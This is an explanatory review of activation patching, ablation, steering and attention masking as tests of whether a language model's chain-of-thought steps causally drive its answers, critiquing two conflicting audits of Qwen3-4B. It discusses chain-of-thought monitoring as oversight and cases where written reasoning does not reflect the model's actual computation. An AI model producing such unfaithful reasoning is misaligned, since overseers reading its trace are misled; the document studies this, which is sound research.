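# When to Trust Internal Interventions on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

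## What it means to intervene on a reasoning step

Large language models often write out intermediate work before they answer a question. Everything a model writes between the question and the final answer is called its chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and the sentences and intermediate results in the trace are its steps. Traces raise accuracy on problems that take several steps. They also look like explanations, so people hope to supervise models by reading them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) count such monitoring among the main oversight mechanisms available for more capable models, and add that it is only as reliable as the link between the written reasoning and the computation behind the answer.

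An internal intervention tests whether a reasoning step affects the model's answer. A researcher changes some of the numbers that the model computes at that step, lets the model continue, and sees whether the answer changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so most experiments use small models whose weights anyone can download. The results are hard to interpret correctly, in large part because of how a model stores and reuses what it has written.

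### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens: words, word fragments, digits, punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

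where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each wipe. Whatever the person wants to keep has to go on the board.

Inside $M$, each token position starts out as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that turns up often in this research). A layer does not replace the vector; it adds to it. In the notation of *Weight Patching* (2026), slightly simplified, layer $l$ makes two additions:

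$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(Z_{l-1}), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(Z'_l)$$

The running total $Z$ is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and most of these interventions change activations. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At every layer, attention computes a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. For a later position, it computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and adds a mix of the values to that position's residual stream, weighted by how well their keys match the query. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the newest position into probabilities for the next token.

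To avoid repeating work, the model stores the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer in a KV cache (*Beyond Speedup*, 2026). Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so nothing the model writes later can change an earlier entry. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens, which is true of an ordinary run but not after someone overwrites an activation. The text then stays the same, but the cache no longer matches it, and there may be no text that would produce that cache.

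The layer of the intervention also matters, because at each layer a later token reads what the step's positions held after the previous layer. A change to the output of layer 20 therefore cannot affect what later tokens read from the step in the first twenty layers. For this reason, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) warn in *Bypassing the Rationale* that a zero effect at a given layer does not prove that the model ignored its trace. The model may have read the step at an earlier layer and moved the content to other positions.

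### Three routes from question to answer

A model is given this invented problem: *Tom buys 3 packs of 2 pens and already has 5 pens at home. How many pens does he have?* It writes "3 × 2 = 6. 6 + 5 = 11. Answer: 11." The step under test is "3 × 2 = 6", and its last token, the "6", is of most interest.

The simplest way for that step to affect later reasoning is through its written tokens. A model with only the text could still read the 6 and add 5 to it.

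The activations at the step's positions can carry more than the symbol. The residual stream at the "6" depends on everything before it, including the question, so it may also encode that the 6 counts pens, that an addition comes next, or even a first version of the 11. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment that replaces the meaningful text of a trace with filler tokens such as dots. A dot has essentially no content, so if its position holds anything useful, the model must have computed it there. Both the symbol and the extra information reach later tokens through the same keys and values, which makes their effects hard to separate from inside the model.

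The answer may also bypass the step. When the model writes 11, it can still attend to the 3, the 2 and the 5 in the question and redo the calculation, or take what it needs from another step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) describes a model that works out the hypotenuse of a right triangle, wrongly writes 16 instead of 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the error. The 13 cannot have come from the written 16. The paper also cites work on how a Claude model solves 36 + 59, which found that the model used stored near-matches for sums of about that size alongside more ordinary addition.

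A model can use all of these routes at once. *Opening the Black Box* reports that models often run several reasoning pathways in parallel during a trace. The model's computation may therefore depend only partly on the step being tested.

### Four interventions

**Patching** copies an activation from one run into another. In the pens example, the researcher first gives the model the same question with 4 packs instead of 3. The model writes "4 × 2 = 8. 8 + 5 = 13", and the researcher saves the residual stream at the "8" after, say, layer 8. This is the donor run. In the receiver run, the model gets the original question. When it reaches its "6", the researcher overwrites the residual stream at that position, after layer 8, with the saved vector, then lets the model continue. The patch succeeds if the answer becomes 13. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane run this kind of test on chains of lookups among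 made-up words, and they count a success only if the answer changes to the one they predicted in advance, a criterion they call flip-to-target. This strictness is useful because a patch that merely damages the model might produce 10 or 12 or nonsense, but there is no particular reason it would produce 13.

The choice of donor determines what the test measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* using short factual prompts without reasoning traces, but the same logic applies to traces. An activation holds many pieces of information at once, such as the language, the topic and the kind of sentence, so a well-chosen donor differs from the receiver in only one of them. The two pen problems differ only in the number of packs and what follows from it. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues choose a very different donor, a run in which the model answers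 without any trace. They measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls, rather than whether the answer flips, and compare this with the fall when they patch equally many random positions outside the trace.

**Ablation** overwrites the activation at the "6", again after layer 8, with a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as all zeros or the average over many inputs, so it needs no donor. The researcher then checks whether the model still answers 11, or how much less probable that answer becomes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) ablates one step at a time, setting the step's vector to zero and decoding the final answer, but in models whose steps are hidden vectors with no written text. Ablation is less selective than patching, because zeros at the "6" remove the product along with whatever else that position held, such as the fact that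 a sum is under way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses "activation patching" for replacement with zeros, averages, noise or donor activations alike, so it is worth checking which replacement a given paper used.

**Steering** adds to the model's activations instead of overwriting them. It replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is a chosen strength, usually at every token the model generates. For example, a researcher might take the mean layer-8 activation over traces in which the model rechecks a line, subtract the mean over traces in which it moves on, and add the difference at layer 8 from the end of the first step onwards. The researcher would then measure how often the model goes back over 3 × 2 and whether the answer changes. Because the addition affects every token from that point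 on, it tests a single step only loosely. Some methods steer at only one position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds a direction for each question from the hidden states of its trace, then turns the last state of a direct-answer prompt towards it once, before the model writes anything.

**Attention suppression** leaves the step's activations unchanged but stops later tokens from attending to them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) masks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and every attention head (the parallel units within an attention layer). It then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each later token, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the pen problem, this would stop the second step from attending to "3 × 2 = 6". The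 token to check is the "6" that begins "6 + 5", because by the time the model reaches 11, the text already contains that second 6 and the first may no longer matter. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes blocking attention does not itself make the model behave strangely.

Intervening on activations differs from the older and easier test, in which the researcher changes the written "6" to "8" and lets the model continue. That edit changes the activations at every layer and leaves a visible mistake, "3 × 2 = 8", in the transcript. The model may correct the mistake, or it may answer 13 simply because it is rereading an altered transcript, which is the objection Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane raise. A patch leaves the text unchanged. In the first few layers, though, the residual stream is still close to a plain encoding of the token, so a patch there is nearly the same as swapping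 the token. The two tests do not always agree, even on the same items.

### What a result is supposed to show

These tests are meant to show that the model's ordinary computation uses the tested step to reach its answer. This is hard to establish because the evidence comes from an altered run, while the conclusion is about unaltered runs.

It also helps to split "uses" into necessity and sufficiency. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt the definitions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to written traces. Let $y$ be the correct answer. In lightly simplified form, the probability that step $s_t$ is necessary is

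$$PN = P\big(A_{do(s_{<t},\ \bar{s}_t,\ s'_{>t})} \neq y \;\big|\; A = y\big)$$

In words: among cases where the model answered correctly, how often does the answer go wrong once someone replaces the step with a corrupted version $\bar{s}_t$ and the model writes the later steps $s'_{>t}$ anew? The probability of sufficiency runs the other way and concerns the whole chain $S$:

$$PS = P\big(A_{do(S)} = y \;\big|\; A \neq y\big)$$

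Sufficiency is how often adding the chain turns a wrong answer into a right one. A sufficient chain can contain unnecessary steps. If the model adds "Check: 11 − 5 = 6" to its pen trace, the whole trace is still sufficient for 11, but the check is not necessary. Yu and colleagues work with text, but the distinction applies equally to activations. Heimersheim and Nanda connect it to the direction of a patch. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests necessity, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency.

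Neither property is the same as the model using the step. A model may use the 6 in its ordinary run and still be able to get 11 from the question without it, in which case it used a step that wasn't necessary.

Sufficiency can mislead in the other direction, as Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) illustrate in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. They copied the activation at a single token from a run with a trace into the same layer at the last position of a run that had to answer directly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 8.7% of the problems right when answering directly, but for 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the correct answer.

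The second figure needs careful reading because one successful patch per problem is enough to count. They patched about half the layers at every token of the trace, which allows around 2,400 attempts for a 150-token trace in a 32-layer model. When they replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked. In the Llama model, patches from verbs succeeded about 42% of the time, compared with only 13% for patches from the numbers going into a calculation. Patches from verbs and other ordinary words also more often led the model to write out a correct line of reasoning. It often looks more as if the patch restarted the model's reasoning than as if it transferred a result. The strongest evidence for this is that some activations produced the right answer in a new run even though the trace they came from had ended in a wrong one.

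### How a test can go wrong

A false null is a finding of no effect for a step that the model does use. For example, a researcher disturbs the "6", the answer stays at 11, and the researcher concludes that the step is decorative, even though the model used it in the ordinary run. A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not reflect how the model uses the step. This can happen when replacing the activations at the "6" with zeros disrupts the model's computation more generally, so it no longer answers 11, and the researcher mistakes this for proof that it relied on the product.

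Both errors have several sources. The replacement may be a poor choice. For example, a donor with 2 packs of 3 pens also gives 6, so it leaves the product unchanged, while zeros remove far more than the product. The new activation may also be unlike any that the model produces on natural inputs, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence of this problem in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Such an activation may change the answer through computation that ordinary runs never use. Other model components or other steps in the trace may supply what the intervention removed. In a long trace, changing one step also alters the text the model writes afterwards, which can undo or magnify the change before any answer appears.

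## Two audits of Qwen3-4B with opposite results

In 2026, two groups used patching to test whether Qwen3-4B relies on its written reasoning, and they got opposite results. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measured a mean score of 0.0000 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each take several facts to answer. On their scale, 0 means no sign that the reasoning matters more than other text, and 1 is the maximum. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched single steps in chains of lookups, and the answer changed to the one they had predicted in 76.9% of cases.

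The two groups did such different things to the model that both numbers could be accurate, so their disagreement doesn't mean that one is a false null or the other a false positive.

### The StrategyQA audit

For a question like *Could a goldfish live in the Dead Sea?*, invented here in the style of the dataset, the researchers build two prompts. One has the question, some supporting text, the phrase "Let's think step by step" and the line "Final answer: No". The other has only the question and the final-answer line. They run the model on both and save the activations at every layer.

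The run on the prompt with the supporting text is the receiver. One layer at a time, the researchers patch in all the reasoning positions from the other run and measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, "No". For the control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and average the results over multiple draws (eight by default).

The supporting text comes from the dataset, not from Qwen3-4B. It consists of facts, a breakdown of the question into smaller questions, and references to evidence. The StrategyQA score therefore measures how the model uses text supplied in its prompt, which may differ from how it uses its own reasoning trace.

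There is even less to test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the prompt goes straight from "Let's think step by step" to the final answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found scores of about zero on nearly all of these items and took this as a sign that the answers do not depend on the reasoning activations, but the prompts contained no reasoning for the answers to depend on. Their prompts for grade-school maths problems do contain full worked solutions, though these also come from a file. On 20 such problems, DialoGPT-large, a model built for conversation, scored between 0 and 0.868, with exactly zero on five of them.

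### What the CoT Mediation Index measures

The score is called the CoT Mediation Index, or CMI. It starts from the drop in the log-probability of the reference answer when the researchers apply a patch:

$$D = \max\big(0,\ \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}\big)$$

There is one drop for the reasoning positions and one for the control positions. Leaving aside some safeguards for very small numbers, the index at a given layer is

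$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{D_{\text{CoT}} - D_{\text{control}}}{D_{\text{CoT}} + D_{\text{control}}}$$

If patching the reasoning gives a drop of 5 and patching the control positions gives a drop of 4, the index is 1/9, or 0.11. If the drops are 0.5 and 0, the index is 1. With natural logarithms, a drop of 5 makes the answer about 150 times less probable, while a drop of 0.5 reduces its probability by only about 40%. The index measures how specific the damage is to the reasoning positions and depends very little on how large the damage is. A model that relies heavily on its reasoning can therefore score 0 if patching the control positions does just as much damage.

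The safeguards do little to change this. The index is set to zero if the total drop is below 0.0001, and the denominator cannot fall below 0.001. A drop of 0.001 at the reasoning positions, with none at the controls, therefore still gives a perfect score, even though the answer's probability falls by only a tenth of a percent.

The clipping in the formula for $D$ instead counts the drop as zero when a patch makes the reference answer more probable. This matters on StrategyQA because the researchers measure the probability of the dataset's reference answer without recording whether the model would have given that answer. If the model gets a question wrong, a patch that removes the reasoning behind the error could make the reference answer more probable, and the index would then show no effect even though the reasoning had one.

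The formula would also give a negative score whenever the control patch did more damage than the reasoning patch, but none of the 40 scores that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues list for individual TruthfulQA and maths items is negative. Presumably they count such cases as zero too.

If so, a mean of 0.0000 is a surprisingly strong result. The StrategyQA script takes the first 20 questions in the file by default, and the mean of 20 non-negative scores rounds to 0.0000 only if their sum is below 0.001. Weak, noisy effects would normally give a higher mean, because the index exaggerates small differences. For example, drops of 0.01 and 0.005 give a score of 0.33. Something more systematic seems to have kept the score at zero. Perhaps Qwen3-4B was just as confident without the notes, or perhaps the procedure itself produced the zeros. The paper's results table also has identical rows for phi-2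 and Qwen3-0.6B, which differ in size and come from different companies. This may be a copying error, but it is a reason to check the raw scores before relying on any single row.

### Lining up two runs of different length

The patch copies activations between the same token positions in the two runs. This is awkward, because the run without reasoning is much shorter.

In the goldfish example, say the question takes up tokens 1 to 12 in both prompts. In the longer prompt, the supporting text fills tokens 13 to 80 and the final-answer line follows. In the shorter prompt, the final-answer line fills tokens 13 to 17. The donor activations for the first five reasoning positions therefore come from the words "Final answer: No", and the donor run has no activations for tokens 18 to 80. The appendix's description of the patch does not include a rule for handling this mismatch.

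The donor activations that do exist may contain the answer whose probability the researchers measure. Inserting them could leak the answer and raise its probability, and clipping would then set that increase to zero.

The control has a related problem. Both prompts begin with the same question, and tokens cannot attend to anything that comes later, so the activations at the question's positions are the same in both runs and copying them across changes nothing. Any control effect has to come from the few positions after the reasoning, where the shorter run again has nothing at the same index. There may also be too few positions to draw from. In the example, the reasoning takes up 68 tokens and only 17 others remain. It's hard to see how this control could measure the model's general sensitivity to patching, as it is meant to.

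These problems follow from the prompt formats and the published description, and the code may handle some of them sensibly. Because of them, a zero has several possible explanations besides a model that ignores its reasoning, though they do not prove that the zero for Qwen3-4B is an artefact.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also run a placebo check, in which they put random noise at the reasoning positions and expect a low index. But a low index would be strange for a model that uses the reasoning. Noise destroys the reasoning too, so it should harm the model's performance more there than at the control positions.

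The paper cautions that information from the reasoning may have reached the answer below the patched layer. Yet it also defines a "Bypass" score as 1 − CMI, so a CMI of zero becomes a bypass of 1, and it describes maths items with that score as consistent with rationalization after the fact. The caveat rules out this inference, but it cannot explain a zero at every layer. Almost none of the information can have reached the answer by the end of the first layer, so a patch there should have an effect if the reasoning matters and the donor is a good one.

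### The lookup audit

Each of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's problems lists facts about made-up names and asks the model to follow a chain of them. An invented example with two links, or hops:

*The blick of Dax is Wug. The tove of Wug is Fep. The tove of Zorp is Kiv. What is the tove of the blick of Dax?*

The model writes "Step 1: Wug. Step 2: Fep. Answer: Fep." To test the first step, the researchers change one fact, so that the blick of Dax is Zorp. On the altered problem, the model writes "Step 1: Zorp" and answers Kiv. The researchers save the residual stream at the tokens of "Zorp". They then replay the original problem and trace through the end of "Wug", overwriting the activations at "Wug" in one layer with the saved ones. The model continues from there, always choosing the most probable token. If it answers Kiv, the step counts as causally load-bearing. Any answer other than Fep or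 Kiv counts as disruption.

The original question does not require the fact about Zorp's tove. The researchers include it so that a model that has taken in the patched name can still reach Kiv. The names are invented, so the model cannot know these facts from training.

The researchers used 50 problems for each length from two to six hops, a total of 250 problems and 1,000 steps. They kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Across 851 patches in the 4B model, the answer changed to the predicted one 78.3% of the time at layer 4 and 76.9% at layer 8, their main layer.

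Inserting the same activations at a random position away from the step produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases at layer 8. Patching after the model had given its answer never changed that answer. When the donor name came from another problem and did not appear in the current one, the model answered with that name in 1% to 15% of cases. These controls make it unlikely that the patch works merely by disrupting the model's computation.

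As a positive control, an intervention that should work if the method works at all, the researchers patched the relevant fact in the prompt, where the model first learns that the blick of Dax is Wug, and let the model write the whole trace again. This changed the answer as predicted in 83% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat 83% as the ceiling and report that patching a written step achieves about 96% of it. But 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%, and the higher figure from layer 4 gives only 94%. 83% is also not a true ceiling, because editing the text of a step changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases.

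The correction is small, and the main finding still holds. But 250 of the 1,000 constructed steps are the last step in their problem, where the patched name is itself the predicted answer and the model only has to copy it to the answer line. Success on these steps shows that the model copies its last line, which is a much weaker finding than that it reasons from an intermediate result.

Qwen3-4B's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of hops. Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. Qwen3-1.7B produced so few usable runs that its figures cover fewer than half of the problems, presumably the ones that were easier for it.

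### Why the effect disappears by layer 20

In the 4B model, patching a step stops working by layer 20 of 36. In the 1.7B model, it stops working between layers 12 and 16 of 28. The step still matters, though, since the same patch at layer 8 changes most answers.

The explanation is the layers at which later tokens read the step. To write Step 2 in the example, the model has to retrieve the name from Step 1. If it does so at layers 9 to 18, say, overwriting the name after layer 20 is too late to affect Step 2.

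An older experiment clearly shows the same pattern. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the activations at "Italy" with those for "France". Replacing them in the lower layers changed the answer to Paris, but in the top third of layers the answer remained Rome. The models had 6 or 7 billion parameters and the prompts were short questions without reasoning, so the result supports the explanation for traces only by analogy.

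*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied actual traces from three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1, that is, trained to imitate its reasoning. The attention heads that attend most from the answer to the reasoning are mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 in the Llama-based model. Changing the activations of key reasoning tokens could flip the answer, and this evidence also pointed to the middle layers.

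The layer where this reading stops varies by task, though, so a researcher cannot assume that a cut-off found on one task holds for another. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the activations of all previous tokens with random vectors. For questions about capitals, the models did as well as usual if only the top 30% or so of the layers were affected. For sums of single-digit numbers, this held only for the top 10%.

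Patching late layers can also make performance worse. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a counting task in which Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, was given 100 meaningless filler tokens before the answer. The model did better when the filler tokens were animal names than when they were Fibonacci numbers. Patching the animal activations into the Fibonacci run at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference, but patching from layer 70 upwards made performance worse than no patch.

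The layer profile also depends on where the patched activation goes. When Mehrafarin and colleagues patched activations from a trace into the last position of a direct-answer prompt, patches to the Llama model succeeded more often in the middle layers (31.4%) and late layers (30.0%) than in the early layers (19.6%). The last position produces the next token, so a late patch there can still take effect without any other position attending to it.

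An average over layers is therefore a poor summary. If Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had averaged over all 36 layers, their figure would have been far below 76.9%, because the patch has no effect in nearly half of them. But averaging alone would not have brought it down to 0.0000.

### Does text editing overstate faithfulness?

The 88.2% comes from the older test, in which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the written "Wug" to "Zorp" in the same steps. When they compared the two tests item by item, 111 of the 851 steps changed the answer only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. They conclude that text editing overstates how faithful a trace is, and advise treating such scores as upper bounds.

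This conclusion takes the patch as the true measure, but the patch is only a partial intervention. In the first eight layers, later tokens that attend to the step's position still get "Wug", and they get "Zorp" only in the layers above. A model that picks up the name mainly in the early layers depends strongly on its written step, but the patch would miss that dependence. The edit changes the name at every layer, so 88.2% may be closer to the truth, and the patch may understate the dependence. Neither paper makes or tests this argument, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane mention that patches in early layers come close to swapping the token.

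They suggest instead that the tests differ because an edit is visible in the model's context and a patch is not. But text affects a model only through its activations. Patching the step before the first layer, where each vector encodes only its token, would give the same result as editing the text, provided the two names had the same number of tokens. The gap must therefore come from the differences between patching before the first layer and patching at layer 8.

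The layer 4 result fits poorly with the partial-intervention argument. Patching at layer 4 exposes half as many layers to the original name as patching at layer 8, so it should close a good part of the gap. It succeeded 78.3% of the time, only 1.4 points more than at layer 8 and well within the margin of error. Either the first four layers account for most of the gap, or something else does. One possible cause is truncation. When the two names had different numbers of tokens, the researchers cut the longer span short, which could leave part of a name unpatched and would lower the success rate at every layer alike. Repeating the comparison with names of equal length, and adding patches at layers 0 to 3, would show how much of the gap remains.

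The positive control also suggests that patches miss some real effects. It tests a fact in the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the faithfulness of the trace cannot affect the result. Patching still falls about five points short of text editing.

The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two hops compared with 6.6 for six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane find this worrying because reasoning looks most fluent and inspires most trust on easy problems. But the model only has to copy the final step, which makes up half of the tested steps in two-hop problems and a sixth in six-hop problems. Copying may use different layers from looking something up. They report results by chain length and not by a step's position in the chain, so we can't tell whether the wider gap comes from easier problems or from more copying.

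Text editing can understate dependence too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model may respond when someone corrupts a step in a maths solution, for example by changing the number of apples a girl buys from 3 to 7. The model may keep the original total, carry the error forward, or correct it by writing something like "Wait, the problem says she buys 3". Flip-to-target counts only carrying the error forward as a success, even though a model that corrects the error must also have read the step.

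### Differences that could explain the disagreement

The two audits share a model and a general method, and not much else.

| | Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes/no questions about the real world | Lookups among made-up names |
| Text under test | Notes from the dataset | Steps the model wrote |
| Extent of the patch | All reasoning positions at once | The name in one step |
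| Donor run | Same question without the notes | Same problem with one fact changed |
| Text after the patch | Fixed, including the answer | Written anew by the model |
| Sign of an effect | The reference answer becomes less probable, more so than under the control patch | The answer becomes the predicted name |
| Control | Other positions, patched from the run without notes | Same activations at a random position, plus a patched fact and two further checks |
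| Headline figure | Mean over layers | Layer 8 |

The difference in tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Qwen3-4B may be able to answer questions about goldfish from its training data without any notes, but it has to work out the tove of the blick of Dax from the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty, which fits this explanation. In the lookup audit, though, adding hops made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B.

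The two donors test different things. In the StrategyQA audit, the donor is a run without the notes, which removes information, so the answer may stay the same if the model can get it from the question. In the lookup audit, the donor is a counterfactual step, which adds information pointing to another answer, and the model may follow it even if it could have answered without the step. A model that can answer with or without the written reasoning could therefore score near zero on the first audit and near 77% on the second, and both results could be correct.

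A fall in log-probability can register an effect too weak to change the answer, and it also counts damage that flip-to-target excludes as disruption. The measure used by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues is therefore more sensitive, until they divide by the total drop and a strong control effect cancels the advantage. Their control may also be too strong or too weak for reasons unrelated to reasoning, given the problems with aligning the two runs. Because the two audits differ in nearly every respect, the published figures cannot show which difference produced the disagreement. Finding out would take an experiment that changes one difference at a time on the same items.

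## What the step's activations are replaced with

An intervention compares two runs, one with the step's own activation and one with a replacement, so its result depends on the replacement as much as on the step. Write $h(x)$ for the step's activation on input $x$, and $M(x; a)$ for the model's output when a researcher sets that activation to $a$. If $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the answer 11, the effect is

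$$E_a(x) = m\big(M(x; h(x))\big) - m\big(M(x; a)\big)$$

The replacement $a$ is the baseline, so the choice of $a$ determines what the intervention tests. In the pen problem, using activations from a donor with 4 packs tests whether it matters that the product is 6 rather than 8. Using zeros tests whether it matters that the position holds anything. A step can easily matter by one test and not by the other.

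### The usual baselines

In the table below, $X'$ is a random input from a reference dataset, $\pi$ is a rule that changes one chosen aspect of the input, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

| Baseline | Replacement for $h(x)$ | At the "6" in the pen problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(X')]$ | The average activation at this point in many problems |
| Resampled | $h(X')$ | The activation from one random problem |
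| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$ | The activation at the "8" when Tom buys 4 packs |
| Noise | $h(x) + \varepsilon$ | A blurred version of the original |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | A vector found by search |

The case for zeros comes from work on components such as attention heads. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that setting a component's output to zero is the same as deleting the component, because a component adds its output to the residual stream. This reasoning doesn't apply to a step, because zeros in the residual stream at the "6" delete everything the position holds, including the digit. Zeros may also act as a false signal, since later layers normally never receive all zeros at a position.

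Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common. An average over hundreds of pen problems removes only the particular number, and still encodes that a multiplication ends here and that the result counts pens. An average over random web text removes much more, so the choice of dataset matters as much as the formula. The mean can also add false information, because the average of the activations for 6, 8 and 15 need not encode "some number". Later layers might process it as one specific number, or be unable to use it.

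A resampled activation is one the model computed for a different input. If that input is a problem about buses, the position may now encode a product of 40, the number of passengers. Resampling thus replaces all the information specific to the pen problem with specific false information. A single draw can be unrepresentative, so researchers need to average the effect over many draws.

A counterfactual donor removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. The 4-pack problem that supplies the "8" has the same 2 pens per pack and 5 pens at home, so a null result rules out only a role for the product. If the model also uses this position to keep track of the 5 pens, patching from this donor won't show it. Noise has a similar weakness because it may leave some of the original information intact.

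### How much of the damage is missing information?

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the damage from a replacement into deletion, the loss of information the model needed, and spoofing, the harm from false information that the replacement adds. The false information may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with other activations and produce a combination that never arose in training.

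Zeros, means, resampled activations and constants all contain no information about the input at hand, so they delete equally much. If one of them does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\ M(X)\big)\Big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the altered output with the model's own unaltered output, not with a reference answer, so questions the model gets wrong still count properly. No other baseline that ignores the input does less damage on average than $a^*$. Resampling, for instance, draws a different constant each time, so its expected damage is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant, $a^*$. Since $a^*$ has no formula, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient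 descent.

They compared the baselines in GPT-2-small, an old and very small model, on prompts with no reasoning trace, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They measured the damage under every baseline for each attention head and each MLP. The counterfactual prompts used random other names, and the "counterfactual mean" is the average activation over such prompts.

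| Baseline | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this baseline's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing activations with zeros did nine times as much damage as replacing them with the best constant, so at least 89% of the effect of zeros was spoofing. The true share may be higher, because even the best constant can add some false information. The ranking of components by importance was also noticeably different with zeros than with counterfactual donors, so zeros distort which components look important as well as how large their effects look. Optimal and counterfactual ablation agree closely, which is a good sign for both because they are constructed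 in completely different ways.

The least damaging baseline can still be the wrong one for a reasoning step. The constant $a^*$ contains no information about the individual input, but it can contain information about the dataset. If most answers in a set of yes/no questions are "yes", the search could settle on a vector that encodes "yes". Ablating the reasoning would then look harmless on most questions, even if the model had relied on it. The search also needs many inputs in which the same position plays the same role. Lookup problems with a fixed format can supply these, but traces in free prose rarely can.

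More recent work suggests that zeroing activations also does a lot of general damage to reasoning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. When prompted to reason, the model solved 65.63% of them. Zeroing the attention heads they had identified as important, at every token the model wrote, reduced this to 0%. But zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.50%, which is over 40% of the full drop. Without this comparison, the full drop would have counted as evidence about the heads they had identified.

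### One example, two rankings

An invented example shows how the baseline can reverse a result. Tom buys 3 packs of 2 pens and has 1 red pen and 4 blue pens at home. The model writes "3 × 2 = 6. 1 + 4 = 5. Answer: 11." Suppose it relies on the written 6 but recomputes 1 + 4 from the question, and uses the position of the "5" mainly as a sign that the working is finished.

A researcher replaces the activation at the "6" or at the "5", either with zeros or with an activation from a counterfactual donor. One donor has 4 packs, which makes the product 8, and the other has 6 blue pens, which makes the sum 7. Either change makes the final answer 13. The table gives the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, for the only three candidate answers.

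| Replaced | Baseline | Logit of 11 | Logit of 13 | Logit of 10 | Gap between 11 and 13 | Probability of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% |
| "6" | Zeros | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 79% |
| "5" | Zeros | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5% |
| "6" | Donor | 4 | 7 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
| "5" | Donor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

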